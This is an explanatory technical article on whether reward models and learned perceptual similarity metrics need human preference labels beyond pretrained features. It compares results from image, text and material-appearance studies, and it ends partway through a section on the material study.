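# Do reward models need human preference labels beyond what pretrained features supply?

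## Reward models, similarity metrics and the judgements they learn from

A reward model is a neural network that scores an output, such as a chatbot's reply, with a single number. Developers train it to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. It is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned language models into assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. A developer trains a language model to answer questions, then collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. The last step can involve thousands or even millions of batches of new replies, far more than people could read, so the reward model replaces the human judge. A reward model can also be used without changing the language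 model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N replies to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

Lambert illustrates the difference this kind of training makes by comparing two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has only been trained to continue text, gives George W. Bush's name and then produces fragments of calendar and encyclopaedia entries. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other later training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The base model had learned the fact before anyone compared two of its replies, so the visible change is in form. If a network at that stage also contains most of the information needed to tell a good reply from a bad one, human comparisons may have little left to add.

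### How a choice becomes a score

The raw material of a reward model is the preference label, a record of which of two outputs a person chose. To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking sports teams by the results of their matches. Each team has a strength p, and the probability that team A beats team B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be positive or negative, gives the form that reward models use:

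P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the two scores are equal. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Reply A is sympathetic and suggests one practice run, while reply B tells them to stop overthinking it. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person will choose A is σ(0.8), or 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The push on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to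 the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 0.69 if they choose B. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes the gap more than twice as hard here as one that confirms them.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this arbitrary constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning by itself. This does no harm in best-of-N, since any scorer that puts the N replies in the right order will pick the same winner.

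The formula also rests on assumptions about people, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every reply has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever reply then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two replies follows a logistic distribution (a Gaussian one would give Thurstone's model, which is older and closely related). On this reading, 69% means that about 69 annotators in 100 would choose reply A. The model poorly describes a population split into two camps with opposite tastes, because it gives each reply one value and treats disagreement as random variation around it.

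A reward model has far less data on each reply than a sports league has on each team. In a chatbot arena, where visitors vote between the replies of two language models, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-model dataset, each reply appears in only one comparison, and the finished model has to score replies that nobody has compared with anything. It must therefore compute the score from features of the text, much as an analyst might rate a new team by its line-up and funding. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features. In current practice, as Lambert describes it, the features come from a language model, and the developer adds a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single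 score. The preference labels can therefore affect the score only through a network that was already trained for another purpose.

### How a triplet becomes a distance

Researchers in computer vision and graphics had been fitting similarity metrics to a slightly different kind of human choice. A similarity metric is a function that returns a number for how alike two items are. To train one, researchers show people triplets of a reference item and two candidates, and ask which candidate is more like the reference. Lagunas, Malpica and colleagues (2019), in *A Similarity Measure for Material Appearance*, did this with pictures of one object rendered in different materials. They preferred comparisons to ratings because people find comparing items easier than putting a number on how different they are, and because raters do not have to share a scale.

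Their network turns each picture x into a feature vector f(x), here a list of 128 numbers. The dissimilarity of two pictures is the squared distance between their vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Write d(a) for the squared distance from the reference to the candidate that most people chose, and d(b) for the squared distance to the other one. The triplet loss is then

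loss = max(0, d(a) − d(b) + μ)

where μ, the margin, is the lead that the chosen candidate must have before the loss falls to zero. Lagunas and colleagues set it at 0.3.

For example, if the reference is at (0, 0), the chosen candidate at (0.3, 0.4) and the other at (0.6, 0.2), the candidates' squared distances from the reference are 0.25 and 0.40. The chosen candidate is already closer, but only by 0.15, which is less than the margin of 0.30. The loss is therefore 0.25 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.15, and training keeps moving the chosen candidate closer to the reference and the other further away. If the first squared distance stayed at 0.25, the triplet would stop affecting training once the second reached 0.55. Had people chosen the other candidate, the loss would have started at 0.45.

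This loss does not require human answers. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, used the same formula on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Their identities determined which two photographs belonged together, so no one had to say which faces looked alike.

### One calculation under two names

The two methods meet if one treats closeness as the reward. Let the score of a candidate be minus its squared distance from the reference, r(a) = −d(a). The Bradley-Terry probability of choosing a over b becomes

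exp(−d(a)) / (exp(−d(a)) + exp(−d(b)))

*Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) gives exactly this formula for stochastic triplet embedding, a 2012 method for placing items in a space so that their distances reproduce people's answers. For the distances above, 0.25 and 0.40, it gives a 54% chance that a person picks the first candidate. Lagunas and colleagues used a similar formula in a second term that they trained on alongside the triplet loss. Each candidate has a similarity s = 1 / (1 + d), and the probability of choosing a is s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). This is the sports-league formula with similarity in place of strength, and it gives 53% for the same two distances.

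Both fields use margin-based and probabilistic methods, so that choice does not distinguish them either. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) covers both types for the same kind of triplet answers. For language models, Lambert reports that Llama 2's developers added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, making it wider where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, and that the Llama 3 team removed it when the gains shrank.

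A reward model and a learned similarity metric are thus both functions fitted to two-way choices, usually on top of a pretrained network, so an experiment that replaces the human choices in one with some other signal is also evidence about the other. That evidence is limited, because a similarity metric always has a known best answer, which is the reference itself at distance zero. Any feature space therefore yields a usable similarity score without human judgements, but it yields no reward until something determines which direction in it counts as better. We should expect human labels to matter more in reward models, and an effect measured on images of materials does not carry over to chatbots at the same size.

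### Which parts of the network learn, and from what

**Pretraining** is a network's original training on a large general task. For images, the classic task is naming the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and Lagunas and colleagues started from a network trained this way. For text, the task is predicting the next word, which is the only training Llama 3.1 405B Base had. Pretrained features are the internal representations that result. They depend on human work, since people labelled ImageNet and wrote the text, but the question here is only about preference labels, which people give by choosing between two outputs.

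A **frozen backbone** is a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while a small part on top is trained. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) froze VGG, an image classifier, and used human choices to learn 1,472 weights, one for each channel of the activations they compared. These weights only change how much each channel counts towards the distance between two images.

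When the part on top is a single weighted sum, it is called a **linear probe**. The image example is again from Zhang and colleagues, whose distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between channels. For text, Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, froze a language model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, averaged its internal states into 2,048 numbers per reply, and fitted a probe to 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which a person chose between two closing replies. On 8,000 other pairs, the probe picked the person's choice 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. The paper is a single-author preprint on one model family. Its first version reported 84.5% for such a probe, but Kirin withdrew that figure because the test examples were derived from the probe's training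 pairs.

**Fine-tuning** updates the pretrained weights. Zhang and colleagues also did this, training every layer of a pretrained classifier on the human choices, and for comparison they trained the same architecture from random weights. Li and colleagues scored written responses about images, first with a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL, a network that takes in both images and text, and then with the backbone unfrozen. They used the same 15,000 curated preference pairs for both.

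An **objective proxy signal** is a training signal that can be computed without human judgements. For images of materials, *The role of objective and subjective measures in material similarity learning* (Delanoy, Lagunas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the human answers with a physical measure of how differently two surfaces reflect light. For text, the signal can be a planted error. Li and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of web captions, such as the colour of a fence from red to blue, and trained the head to score the original higher. Lambert mentions a version from mathematics, in which the chosen reply is a correct solution to a problem and the rejected reply an incorrect one. In both cases the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, and only the source of the labels changes.

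### The comparison that would answer the question

The comparison needs three models with the same architecture and pretraining. One is then trained on human choices, another is trained in the same way on an objective proxy signal, and the third gets no further training. All three are tested on the same test judgements, which are human choices used only for evaluation. A model's agreement is the share of these choices it predicts. In these terms, the question is how much higher agreement is for the model trained on human choices than for the other two. Any gain has to fit between chance, at 50%, and a noise ceiling somewhere below 100%, because people disagree with one another.

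Measuring what human labels add requires comparing networks that start from the same pretrained features. The network of Lagunas and colleagues matched human answers more often than older hand-written formulas did, but it had both deep pretrained features and human labels, while the formulas had neither. Its success cannot be credited to the labels until a similar network without them has been evaluated on the same test.

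An untrained model is easy to build for images, because it can simply measure the distance between feature vectors. Language is harder. One can prompt the network to say which of two replies is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them, but the two methods may give different answers. A linear probe leaves the backbone unchanged, but it doesn't count as untrained because the probe itself learns from human choices. Kirin's result is evidence that a frozen language model holds some information about which reply people will prefer, but it took 32,000 human choices to locate that information in those 2,048 numbers. Only a second probe, trained on planted errors or correct answers and tested on the same pairs, could show whether those labels would have located the same information.

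## How much of human judgement pretrained features already predict

### Three levels of use

A developer can use a pretrained network to predict human choices at three levels. At the first, the developer reads the features directly and picks the candidate closer to the reference. At the second, human choices train a readout on the frozen backbone, which for a similarity metric can be one weight per feature:

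d(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ (fₖ(x) − fₖ(y))²

where fₖ(x) is the k-th feature of image x. At the third level, fine-tuning, human choices also change the features f themselves.

Suppose one feature tracks colour and another tracks shape. The reference is at (0, 0), candidate A at (0.6, 0.1) and candidate B at (0.2, 0.5). Before training on human choices, both features count equally and the model picks B, whose squared distance from the reference is 0.29, against 0.37 for A. People who judge by shape will choose A. Training on their choices would lower the weight on colour. At a weight of 0.2, the squared distances become 0.08 for A and 0.26 for B, so the model also picks A. The features already captured both differences, and the labels only determined how much each one counts. If the network had no feature for shape, no set of weights could give the right answer, and only fine-tuning could help.

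A gain from the first level to the second therefore means the labels helped pick out information the network already contained. A further gain from fine-tuning means the labels changed what the network computes. Fine-tuning can instead make predictions worse on unfamiliar images, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can fit the peculiarities of its training triplets.

### Damaged photographs

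Zhang and colleagues tested all three levels on one dataset, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS). They cut 64-by-64-pixel patches from photographs, made two damaged versions of each patch, and asked online workers which version was closer to the original. The patches are too small to show much of a scene, so people mostly compare things like blur, colour and noise.

The training set has about 151,000 triplets with two answers each, all with artificial damage. The damage comes from standard edits such as blurring, shifting and compression, and from 96 small neural networks that leave typical artefacts. The test set has five answers per triplet. About 9,400 of its triplets show the same kinds of damage, while 26,900 show the outputs of real software for enlarging images, interpolating video frames, removing blur and adding colour. The training set contains no output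 from that software, so these triplets test whether a model can apply what it learned to kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

A model's score on each triplet is the share of people who agree with it. If four out of five chose the left patch, a model that picks it scores 80%. A person with the same 80% chance of choosing left would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average. Calculated this way, the human score over all six test sets is 73.9%. The noise ceiling is higher because a model that always picked the majority's answer would beat a typical individual. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) estimates the ceiling at about 80% by simulating an ideal model on the same votes.

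The table gives agreement in percent, as Zhang and colleagues report it.

| Model | Similarity labels | Artificial damage | Real software | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIMc, the best classical formula | none | 70.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Network with random weights | none | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| BiGAN, trained on unlabelled images | none | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| AlexNet, trained to name objects | none | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
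| AlexNet, frozen, with learned weights | yes | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | yes | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| AlexNet, trained from scratch | yes | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Human score | | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

The classical formulas compare pixels or small local patterns. A network with random weights scored only half a point higher than the best of them, so architecture alone explains very little. Training on a large visual task added several points, even when the task used no human labels. BiGAN, which learns to generate and encode images without object labels, came within half a point of AlexNet.

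The best model trained on human choices beat FSIMc by 6.4 points overall. AlexNet's features supplied 5.1 of those points, or 80%, before any training on similarity judgements. This share varied with the network and the test. VGG, the other classifier most often used for this purpose, gained 3.2 points when its features were used directly and 5.4 with learned weights, a share of 59%. On the output of real software, the best network not trained on human choices gained 4.4 points over FSIMc, or 94% of the 4.7 gained by the best network that was. On artificially damaged images, AlexNet's features alone gave 64% of the gain it showed after fine-tuning. Labels contributed most where the test images resembled the training images.

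These shares also depend on how badly the classical formulas do, and BAPPS is a difficult test for them because it includes shifts and warps, which SSIM, a widely used formula, was not designed to handle. On TID2013, an older collection of distorted images, AlexNet's features came close to FSIMc, the best classical formula there, but did not beat it.

With the pretrained networks frozen, training on roughly 300,000 human answers raised agreement with human judgements of the real software's output by 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet, a much smaller classifier, and 1.5 for VGG. The learned weights show that training improved the AlexNet metric mainly by removing channels. Of the 1,152 channels in the layers that Zhang and colleagues compared, about half received a weight of zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% in the fifth.

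Fine-tuning brought VGG to 81.4% on artificial damage, close to the human score of 82.6%. On the output of real software, fine-tuned VGG reached 64.0%, slightly less than the 64.1% it got from learned weights alone, and fine-tuned AlexNet scored lower than its own unmodified features. Fine-tuning probably taught the networks a good deal about the kinds of damage in the training set but little about similarity elsewhere.

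AlexNet trained from scratch on human labels scored 70.2%, the highest in the study. Human labels can therefore bring a network with random initial weights to about the same score as training on object recognition does. A researcher who trained only this model might credit its whole lead over FSIMc to the human labels, but a network that had never seen them scored 1.3 points lower.

### Better classifiers and worse metrics

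Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for object recognition tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.64). If that held generally, stronger pretraining would steadily reduce what human labels add. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 722 ImageNet classifiers that varied in depth, width, length of training and other settings. They measured each network's agreement with people on BAPPS by direct reading.

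Agreement with human judgement rose with classification accuracy up to a modest level and then fell. The six-layer ResNet-6 reached 69.1%. The 200-layer ResNet-200 classifies far better but reached only 67.6%, or 69.5% when its training was stopped within the first few epochs. Kumar and colleagues checked several possible causes of the decline, including insensitivity to distortion and reliance on fine detail, but none explained it.

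Kumar and colleagues got their top score, 70.2%, from a ResNet-6 that they stopped training early, averaging each feature over the image before comparing images. This equals the score of Zhang and colleagues' best network trained on similarity labels, though the ResNet-6's weights were trained without any. However, Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and distance function using scores on the BAPPS test judgements, so human choices still influenced the result, and the best score among so many candidates will owe a little to luck. They also expect that larger networks would score higher still if trained directly on BAPPS.

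The Perceptual Information Metric, from 2020, supports the same conclusion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports that it learns its features without annotated labels and is still competitive with Zhang and colleagues' metric, which was trained on human judgements.

Labels did not make up for a poor choice of network either. When Kumar and colleagues trained a linear layer on human choices, the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 narrowed from 1.5 points to 0.8, with ResNet-6 still ahead. On BAPPS, the choice of network and the length of its pretraining mattered about as much as the labels. The best early-stopped ResNet scored 2.5 points above EfficientNet-B5, the weakest modern classifier in the study, while weights learned from human labels had added 0.9 points to AlexNet and 2.2 to VGG.

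### Whole images and kinds of object

BAPPS leaves out most of what a picture shows, by design. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgements on whole images that differ in features such as pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. They made 100,000 triplets with an image generator, showed them to people in up to ten rounds, and dropped a triplet once anyone disagreed. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes each.

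Fu and colleagues' strongest starting point joins the features of three networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. Reading these features directly matched 90.8% of the human choices. Training a small head on the frozen features raised this to 93.4%, though the head has one hidden layer and is therefore somewhat more flexible than a linear readout. Fine-tuning the networks raised it to 96.2%. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Adjusting about 0.67% of each network's parameters this way worked better than adjusting all of them.

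Labels cut the error rate from 9.2% to 3.8%, a far larger effect than on BAPPS. This is partly because Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous triplets, which pushed the noise ceiling close to 100% and left room for an improvement to show. Their test set is also a random tenth of the collection they trained on, so it resembles the artificial damage in BAPPS more than the real software.

Training on NIGHTS also raised agreement on BAPPS, but lowered it on THINGS, a dataset of similarity judgements about different kinds of object. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making a quick judgement go by appearance more than by category. "Similar" has several senses, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. Labels collected under one set of instructions train the metric on one of these senses, and can lower its agreement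 with people given different instructions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also separated two kinds of similarity, coarse and fine-grained, in six vision models. Only agreement on coarse similarity was associated with features that people could interpret.

In a user study, people preferred DreamSim's image-search results 36.8% of the time and those of OpenCLIP, the runner-up, 28.7%. The study did not include DreamSim's three networks combined without tuning on human labels, so it is unclear how much of DreamSim's lead came from the labels and how much from combining the networks.

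In THINGS, people saw photographs of three objects, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out, so chance is 33.3%. The noise ceiling, estimated from repeated answers to 1,000 of the triplets, is 67.2%. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) first predicted the odd one out directly from the features, by pairing the two objects with the closest vectors and choosing the third. They then trained a linear readout on human answers and tested it on objects absent from its training. The readout is a square matrix, which can combine features as well as reweight them.

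A linear readout trained on human labels raised AlexNet's agreement with people from 50.5% to 53.8%. It raised the agreement of CLIP ViT-L/14, a much stronger network that learned by matching images to captions, from 46.7% to 60.6%. CLIP thus went from trailing AlexNet to leading it by almost seven points. A linear readout can only rearrange what the features contain, so CLIP's features already contained most of the relevant distinctions, but plain distance obscured them. Plain distance, which uses no labels, accounts for 84% of AlexNet's final above-chance agreement and only 49% of CLIP's. A low score from plain distance is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information, and in CLIP's case human labels made the information usable.

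These labels also carried over to other datasets better than those in NIGHTS. The matrices learned on THINGS raised agreement on two datasets in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity. But they did not close the gap to the ceiling. Every image-and-text network ended between 60% and 61.5%, although the training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that more images of the same sort will not help much, and that networks may need a different form of supervision while learning their features.

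*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) continued this work with 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. A linear transform trained only to maximise agreement with human judgments tended to make the features less useful for other tasks. The paper therefore added a second training term to preserve which images are close neighbours in the original feature space. This improved both agreement and performance on other vision tasks, according to the review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023).

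Studies of newer models still report gains from human labels. Because "similar" is ambiguous, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) names the aspect that people should compare and collects triplets for each one. A model trained on these judgements agreed with people more often than current vision-language models and earlier methods, whether or not those methods involved training. The paper attributes this to fine differences that captions and the outputs of vision-language models do not reliably record. The comparison is between complete systems, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) makes a similar claim for short clips of social scenes and tests it on 50 videos that do not appear in any training triplet.

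Fu et al. and Muttenthaler et al. compared training on human labels with no further training. Both found gains, so pretrained features alone leave room for improvement. But neither group trained the same network on a non-human signal, as Delanoy et al. did for materials, and such a signal might have produced part of the gains.

### Human-labelled heads on frozen text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and a reply. The distance between embeddings cannot rank replies on its own, so for text the comparison starts with a trained head.

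Sun and colleagues analyse such heads mathematically. They treat the embedding Ψ as fixed and assume that the true reward is some function of it, r(Ψ(x, y)) for prompt x and reply y. Human choices then train only a small network that approximates r, with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the reward function is smooth enough and training gets close to the best possible fit, the error in the predicted choice probabilities falls with the number of comparisons n at least as fast as

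n^(−s / (s + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s is larger for smoother reward functions. With s = 2 and d = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so four times as many labels halve the bound. With d = 2,048, the size of the embeddings in Kirin's experiment, ten times as many labels lower it by about 0.2%. This is a worst case, and a head can learn much faster if the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding. The formula itself gives little reason to expect that a frozen head will do well on a realistic number of labels.

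If two replies have the same embedding, any reward head that uses it will give them the same score, however many comparisons it learns from. For instance, one wrong digit in a long solution may barely change an embedding that averages all of the model's internal states. Fine-tuning the model can make the embedding more sensitive to that digit.

It is hard to say how far frozen heads trail fine-tuned models in practice. Kirin's linear probe picked the human choice in 61.5% of pairs from HH-RLHF. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same dataset with LoRA. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, which measures how reliably a scorer ranks a positive case above a negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The two results can't be compared directly because the networks differ and ROC-AUC is not the share of pairs a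 model gets right. Kirin's frozen head probably does trail the fine-tuned models, as a frozen head did by 2.8 points in DreamSim.

Oprea and Bâra then gave the scoring head four more inputs: the length of the reply, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score, and how close it was in meaning to the prompt. All ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84. Some of the gain may come from outside knowledge, since a toxicity scorer is usually trained separately. But length and refusals are visible in the text the models had already processed, so the embeddings could have carried both. Fine-tuning on human choices had apparently not taught the models to make full use of them.

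## Material similarity: one network design trained on people and on a physical measure

In 2019, Lagunas and colleagues trained a network on human choices about the appearance of materials. A year later, Delanoy and colleagues, a group that included four of the same researchers, trained the same network design on a physical measure computed with a formula. They wanted to find out how much of the original network's success was due to the human answers.

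### 114,840 answers about 100 materials

A surface's bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) gives the amount of light it reflects for each pair of incoming and outgoing directions. Plaster, for example, scatters light almost evenly, while a mirror reflects nearly all of it in one direction. The MERL database contains measured BRDFs for 100 real materials, including paints, metals, fabrics and plastics. Lagunas and colleagues rendered each material on 13 objects under six kinds of natural lighting. They also showed two of the objects from a second viewpoint, which made 15 views and a total of 100 × 15 × 6 = 9,000 images.

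The human study used 100 views, one per material, all showing the same object in the same light. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared them in triplets of one reference and two candidates. By the paper's count, 100 materials allow 495,000 such comparisons, so getting five answers to each would have taken almost 2.5 million answers. Lagunas and colleagues instead chose the triplets adaptively. After a random start, they ran 25 rounds, each adding ten new pairs of candidates for every reference. They chose the pairs whose answers were expected to add the most information to the earlier ones. This reduced the total to about 26,000 triplets. Every batch included ten repeats, and the researchers rejected anyone who contradicted themselves on two or more of them. The study had 603 participants, and 114,840 valid answers remained.

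A network trained on answers about one object might learn little about others, so Lagunas and colleagues repeated the test with 2,500 triplets that used other shapes and lighting. The majority chose the same material as before 84.6% of the time, and 80% of the time when shape and lighting also varied within the triplet. The researchers therefore treated each answer as applying to the three materials, regardless of the images. An answer about chrome, nickel and felt could then label any three pictures of those materials, so answers about 100 pictures covered 7,800 training images.

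The researchers started with a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on the sum of the triplet loss and the probability-based term described earlier.

On test images showing the 100 training materials on a new shape, the network picked the majority's choice 80.69% of the time, compared with 77.53% for individual people and 67.40% for the best earlier measure. It matched 73.97% of individual answers, against a noise ceiling of 83.79%. Its agreement with the majority was 90.4% for fabrics and 83.1% for metals, but only 62.4% for organic materials, where individual people reached 73.1%.

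Lagunas and colleagues also trained a version without human answers. One part of its loss trained the network to name the material in a picture, and the other trained it to place pictures of the same material close together and pictures of different materials far apart. This version reached 58.44%. Adding the human answers raised that by 22 points, so they look very valuable on that comparison.

However, the comparison changed two things at once. Both parts of that loss treat nickel as just as wrong a match for chrome as felt, so the network learned which pictures show the same material but got no information about which different materials are more alike. The human answers provided that information, but a formula that measures the distance between materials can also show whether nickel or felt is closer to chrome.

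### The formula

Delanoy and colleagues chose the cube-root cosine-weighted metric, which comes from a 2012 paper by Adria Fores, James Ferwerda and Jinwei Gu. It is a variant of the root-mean-square difference, which squares the gap between two BRDFs for each pair of directions, averages the squares and takes the square root. Before comparing the BRDFs, the variant weights each reflectance value by the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives, because slanted light spreads over a larger area and contributes less. It also takes a cube root of each value, which keeps highlights from dominating the result.

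Suppose one material reflects 1,000 units at its highlight and another reflects 500, while away from the highlight they reflect 0.10 and 0.05. The gap at the highlight is then 10,000 times the gap elsewhere, so the matte part of the surface hardly affects the comparison. Taking the cube root of each value first reduces that ratio to about 22.

In the test by Lagunas and colleagues, the plain root-mean-square difference agreed with the majority 64.7% of the time. Cosine weighting alone made no difference, and the version with the cube root reached 67.4%. In *A Neural Quality Metric for BRDF Models*, Kavoosighafi, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that such numerical errors between BRDFs often miss differences that are obvious in a rendered image, and they propose a neural metric that incorporates perceptual information.

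The formula is an objective proxy signal, but it still reflects human influence. It comes from *Toward a Perceptually Based Metric for BRDF Modeling*, by Fores and colleagues, and it agreed best with people among the BRDF formulas that Lagunas and colleagues tested. Without human answers, a developer would not have known which formula to pick.

### Two points apart

Delanoy and colleagues presented their experiment as a two-page abstract and a poster at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2020. They compared three networks. The first was the human-trained network of Lagunas and colleagues. The second had an analogous architecture, loss and training scheme, but was trained to mimic the cube-root formula. The third was trained to name the material in each image. They measured agreement with the human answers as before, on colour images and on grey versions of them.

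The table gives agreement with the majority's choice, in percent. The cube-root formula has no entry for grey images because it works on BRDFs.

| Model | Training signal | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network, as Lagunas and colleagues reported it | human answers | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| Human-trained network, as Delanoy and colleagues reported it | human answers | 82 | 81 |
| BRDF-trained network | cube-root formula | 80 | 80 |
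| Classification network | names of materials | 59 | 68 |
| Cube-root formula | none | 67.4 | |
| Individual people | | 77.5 | |

On colour images, the network trained on people's judgements scored two points higher than the one trained on the formula, and on grey images it scored one point higher. The classification network scored far lower than both. It gained nine points when the images were grey, and Delanoy and colleagues conclude that it had relied on colour in a way that people did not. Colour helps to identify which of 100 materials a picture shows, but it is apparently a poor guide to which of two other materials people will find more similar to the one shown.

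On colour images, training on the formula instead of material names raised agreement by 21 points, and training on human answers instead of the formula raised it by another 2. Human answers therefore accounted for about a tenth of the 23-point gap between the classification network and the human-trained one. The share was similar on grey images, where the gains were 12 points and 1 point. Most of the 22-point gain in the earlier comparison thus seems to have come from learning degrees of similarity, which a network could learn nearly as well from a formula, without annotators.

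### How a student can beat its teacher

In machine learning, a student is a network that learns from another model's answers, and the other model is its teacher. Here the teacher was a formula that agreed with people 67% of the time, while the student trained to imitate it agreed with them 80% of the time. This result is strange because a student that copied the formula perfectly would also have scored 67%.

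The student must therefore have answered differently from the formula on at least 13% of the triplets, assuming that both figures refer to the same ones, and most of these different answers must have matched people's. If the two differed on 23%, for example, the student agreed with people on 18% and the formula agreed with them on the other 5%. Delanoy and colleagues do not report how often the student reproduced the formula's answers, which would show whether the network learned the formula closely and corrected a few of its errors, or learned it only roughly.

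When annotators give noisy labels, a network can do better than its labels because they contradict one another and the network learns the majority answer. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because a root-mean-square difference is an ordinary geometric distance, so the formula's answers are all consistent with one another. The network's 128 dimensions were also enough to represent those answers exactly, since any 100 points separated by such distances fit into 99 dimensions.

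More likely, the network never learned the formula's finer distinctions. It computes its vectors from pictures, and materials that look alike tend to get similar vectors, which in effect pools the formula's answers across those materials. If five answers are independent and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time. That this matches the student's score is a coincidence. The formula's errors are not independent, so the real benefit of pooling would be smaller. Pooling would not correct an error that the formula makes about all shiny plastics.

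The network trained on the formula also had different information from the formula itself. The formula compares measurements for every combination of directions, including many that hardly affect a given picture. The network received only the pictures, as the participants did, so it could not use a physical difference that is invisible in the rendering, however much weight the formula gives it.

A later replication suggests that this could matter a lot. In a bachelor's thesis from the University of Zaragoza, *Estimación de la similitud en la apariencia de materiales*, Ye (2025) reran the human-trained network and several formulas on the original test. The BRDF formulas scored about the same as before, with 67.2% for the cube-root version. But SSIM, a classical formula that compares images, scored 78.2%, compared with the 64.7% that Lagunas and colleagues had reported. If the new figure is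 right, just moving from BRDFs to images gives 11 of the 13 points that separate the student from its teacher.

It is unclear which figure is correct. Ye suggests that the two studies may have implemented SSIM differently or used different versions of a software library, but does not establish the cause. Two other formulas that compare images scored only 67.2% and 62.9% in the original study, so comparing images does not guarantee a good score. SSIM also benefits here because every picture shows the same object from the same angle. It could not recognise chrome on a teapot as similar to chrome on a dragon. Still, the 14-point discrepancy in this baseline is large compared with the two-point difference between the human-trained and BRDF-trained networks, and someone should resolve it.

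Starting from ImageNet weights may also have helped. Lagunas and colleagues did so, and Delanoy and colleagues describe their training scheme as analogous. Zhang and colleagues showed, using damaged photographs, that features learned from ImageNet can beat hand-written formulas at matching human judgments before any training on similarity. A network that starts with such features and learns the formula only partially could therefore match people's judgments better than the formula does.

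### What the two networks learned

The two networks reached nearly the same agreement but arranged the materials quite differently. Delanoy and colleagues took a random tenth of the training images, scaled their feature vectors to the same length, and computed the distance between every pair. They displayed these distances in a dissimilarity matrix, a square grid in which each cell shows the distance between two images. They ordered the images along both sides by reflectance, from matte materials through glossy plastics to metals, so groups of similar materials appear as blocks.

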